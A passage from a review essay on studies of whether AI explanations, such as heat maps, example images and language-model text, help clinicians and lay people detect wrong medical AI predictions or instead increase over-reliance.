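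|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from the biased model. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval excludes full protection, which would have required a benefit of about 11 points, but the maps may have helped a little. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions and so had little chance to notice a pattern.

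Malcom and Smith describe one of the biases in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and the heat map highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as areas of low bone density. To detect the fault, a clinician had to notice that the map was highlighting bone, remember that bones thin with age, and conclude that the model was using age as a sign of pneumonia. In a GAM with a column for age, the same fault would appear as a jump at 80 in the age curve. That would be easier to see, though most of the data scientists who saw a false spike at age 38 did not question it.

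Another approach, which doesn't require clinicians to interpret a heat map, is to withhold predictions that are likely to do harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and 45 cases of the same kind. Withholding some predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased false negatives, where clinicians miss a condition that is present.

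### Explanations of accurate models

Several smaller studies have tested whether explanations add anything to a good model's predictions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions and 88.5 per cent with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

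Dermatologists gained slightly more from explanations designed to resemble their own reasoning. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 per cent accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7 per cent when explanations were added. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but this does not by itself show that they relied on it more wisely.

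The kind of explanation may also matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a radiology experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which explanations that pointed to features of the image improved doctors' accuracy more than explanations based on typical examples. The explanations also made doctors more receptive to the model's advice, and doctors were largely unaware of this influence. The paper also reports earlier work by Gaube and colleagues, who found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly.

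### Skin lesions judged by lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reported a larger study that tested both groups. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. DHInsights' news report on the journal version, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), gives the same main figures as the preprint.

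In the first experiment, 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. All participants saw a deep network's prediction and confidence for each photograph. The network was right on ten of the 12 and wrong on two for every participant. Depending on their group, participants also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, a short text by GPT-4V (a language model that can process images), or nothing more.

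The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the network's diagnosis, whether right or wrong, and asked it for the reasons. GPT-4V had no access to the network's calculations, so its explanation was an argument for the diagnosis and could match the network's basis for it only by coincidence.

Across all groups, people's accuracy rose from 69.7 per cent without the network to 75.8 per cent with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each group.

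| What people saw | All photographs | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text by the language model | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The language model's text gave people the largest gain in accuracy when the network was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. Neither difference from the bare prediction was statistically significant on its own, but the overall swing was significantly larger with text (34.5 points) than without it (23.2 points, p = 0.03). People were more accurate overall with text than with the bare prediction because the network was right five times out of six. If the same effects held for a worse network, people would be less accurate with text than with the bare prediction once the network was right less than about 58 per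 cent of the time.

Almost all of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points because people using the network raised fewer false alarms. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance, so the network did not clearly help people find cancers.

Three dermatologists had rated the quality of the explanations. When the network was right, low-quality text improved people's accuracy more than low-quality heat maps or similar images did. The text rarely invented features. More often, it applied real criteria to ambiguous ones. For one unusual but harmless mole, it supported the wrong diagnosis of melanoma on the grounds that the two halves did not match. A lay person can see the mismatch but may not know that harmless moles can also be uneven.

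### Whether physicians resist wrong advice

The second experiment used a much harder task, in which 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of many different skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without the network, their first diagnosis was right in 11.5 per cent of cases. The network's suggestions raised this by about 21 percentage points. The gain was largest with the bare prediction (25.8 points) and smallest with the language model's text (17.7 points), though this difference was not statistically significant.

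Wrong suggestions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, with or without explanations, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the network's errors. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the network's answer against it, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an initial opinion.

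But the accuracy of physicians who are right about one time in nine can't fall much further. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the network's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, yet their accuracy stays the same. The result is therefore weaker evidence of resistance than it appears. The lay people's accuracy could fall much more, so comparing the two groups' losses is misleading. The researchers say that the two experiments are not directly comparable.

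To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the network was wrong, and found fewer of them among physicians than students. But this measure mixes deference with skill. In the lay experiment, for example, someone who ignored the network and was right half the time would have a one in four chance of missing both photographs that the network got wrong. Deferential participants were also less accurate before they saw any advice, as you would expect if the measure partly reflects skill.

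The timing of the advice may also have mattered. Some participants made a diagnosis before they saw the network's answer, and others saw its answer from the start. Among physicians who received text, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the network's answer came first. The researchers assigned the order at random, so skill is a less likely explanation here. But with 153 physicians in eight groups, each group had about 19, so the difference amounts to three or four people. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders.

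Explanations did benefit physicians in one way. The physicians' confidence correlated more closely with whether they were right when they had the language model's text (0.49) than when they worked without the network (0.08).

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that a language model's advice raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But when the advice was wrong, physicians who were right at first kept their answer only 64.6 per cent of the time. This measure avoids the problem of low starting accuracy because it counts only cases in which the physician's first answer was right.

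In that experiment, physicians adopted the model's correct advice 77 per cent of the time when a citation supported it, compared with 34 per cent otherwise. But they resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time when a citation supported it, compared with 92 per cent otherwise. Links to sources had the opposite effect on wrong answers from the invented system Theta, probably because people could use those sources to spot a mistake, which they can't do with a source that supports the wrong answer. Wrong answers with a supporting citation may also be more plausible in themselves, which would explain some of the difference.

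These results do not show that medical training protects people from persuasive explanations in general. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes the clinical research as showing that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give a model's advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

### Telling lay users about a model's limits

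A warning about a model might make lay people more careful even if they cannot judge its explanations. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment. A representative sample of 418 people in the UK rated a network's predictions for 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw scores for how likely it was to be melanoma and how reliable the prediction was. They also saw a saliency map made with integrated gradients, which included an outline of the lesion drawn by experts.

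The researchers varied what people learned beforehand. One group saw no examples of predictions. Three other groups saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the network's prediction and map, even though the lesion was the same. The researchers expected this group's ratings to match the network's real performance most closely.

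The warning was the only introduction that reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the network's performance, but it did not reliably affect their trust in the system as a whole. The set of 15 lesions people saw mattered much more than what they had learned beforehand. The measure may partly explain this, because it compares each person's ratings with how well the network did on that person's lesions. If everyone rated every prediction 70 out of 100, they would look well calibrated only on a set where the network was right 70 per cent of the time.

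People did not become more accurate in their ratings over the 15 cases either. They never found out the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. They also struggled to distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy.

The study included some lesions because the information about them conflicted. For one, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and the map overlapped the experts' outline by 90 per cent, but the reliability score was 11. A map can highlight the right area even when the prediction is doubtful, and a lay person who saw only the map would have no reason to question it.

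Everyone saw the same kind of map, so the experiment cannot show whether maps help. It also measured trust rather than reliance, since people rated the predictions but did not have to make a diagnosis.

### What health care studies measure

Studies in this field do not typically measure reliance directly. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases in May 2024 and found 82 health care studies that tested explanations of real models on suitable users. They note that most evaluations of explanations concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* reports that Gaube and colleagues found clinicians could say they were sceptical of a model's advice and still rely on it.

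Participants' performance can reveal over-reliance only if they sometimes receive wrong advice and the researchers report those cases separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, as its authors acknowledge, so an explanation that made participants agree blindly would have looked like a success.

Physicians' opinions of explanations are also a poor guide. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88 per cent agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians preferred a box drawn around the relevant area together with a written report. Yet across all the kinds of explanation tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

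None of these experiments compares an explanation of a table with an explanation of an image for the same patients, which would be the most direct test of whether findings about reliance transfer. The related *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares a single piece of AI advice with separate advice for each type of data. Separate advice made people less likely to override the AI when it was wrong. Written explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice but did not measurably change how often they overrode wrong advice (37.7 per cent with explanations and 40.0 per cent without). The study's four conditions vary only whether the advice is split and whether it comes with a written explanation, so they cannot separate the effect of explaining a table from that of explaining an image.

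### What simulated cases leave out

Most of these studies used simulated cases, without much of what clinicians normally have. Xu and colleagues' physicians diagnosed patients from a photograph, without an examination or medical history. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants used their own devices and could not go back to an earlier image while examining a case. Their accuracy was lower than expected, and qualified radiographers did not do significantly better than students. People who find a task unusually hard have more reason to follow a model, so these conditions may exaggerate over-reliance.

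Time pressure probably has the opposite effect. Clinicians in a busy clinic have less time to compare a heat map with an X-ray or question a written explanation, so over-reliance could be worse there than in an online survey.

The effect of repeated use is harder to predict. Over months, clinicians could learn which patients a model tends to get wrong, especially if biopsies or later tests show them the right answers. They could also stop checking a model that is nearly always right. Half of the predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' study came from a biased model, and in the lay experiment on skin lesions, one in six predictions was wrong. A model in a hospital may make mistakes much less often, and people could be less alert to them.

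Mistakes in a survey also harm nobody. In the maze experiment, larger rewards for correct answers reduced over-reliance, so responsibility for a real patient might lead clinicians to check more carefully. But it might also make them reluctant to overrule a model if they expect to be blamed for overruling one that was right.
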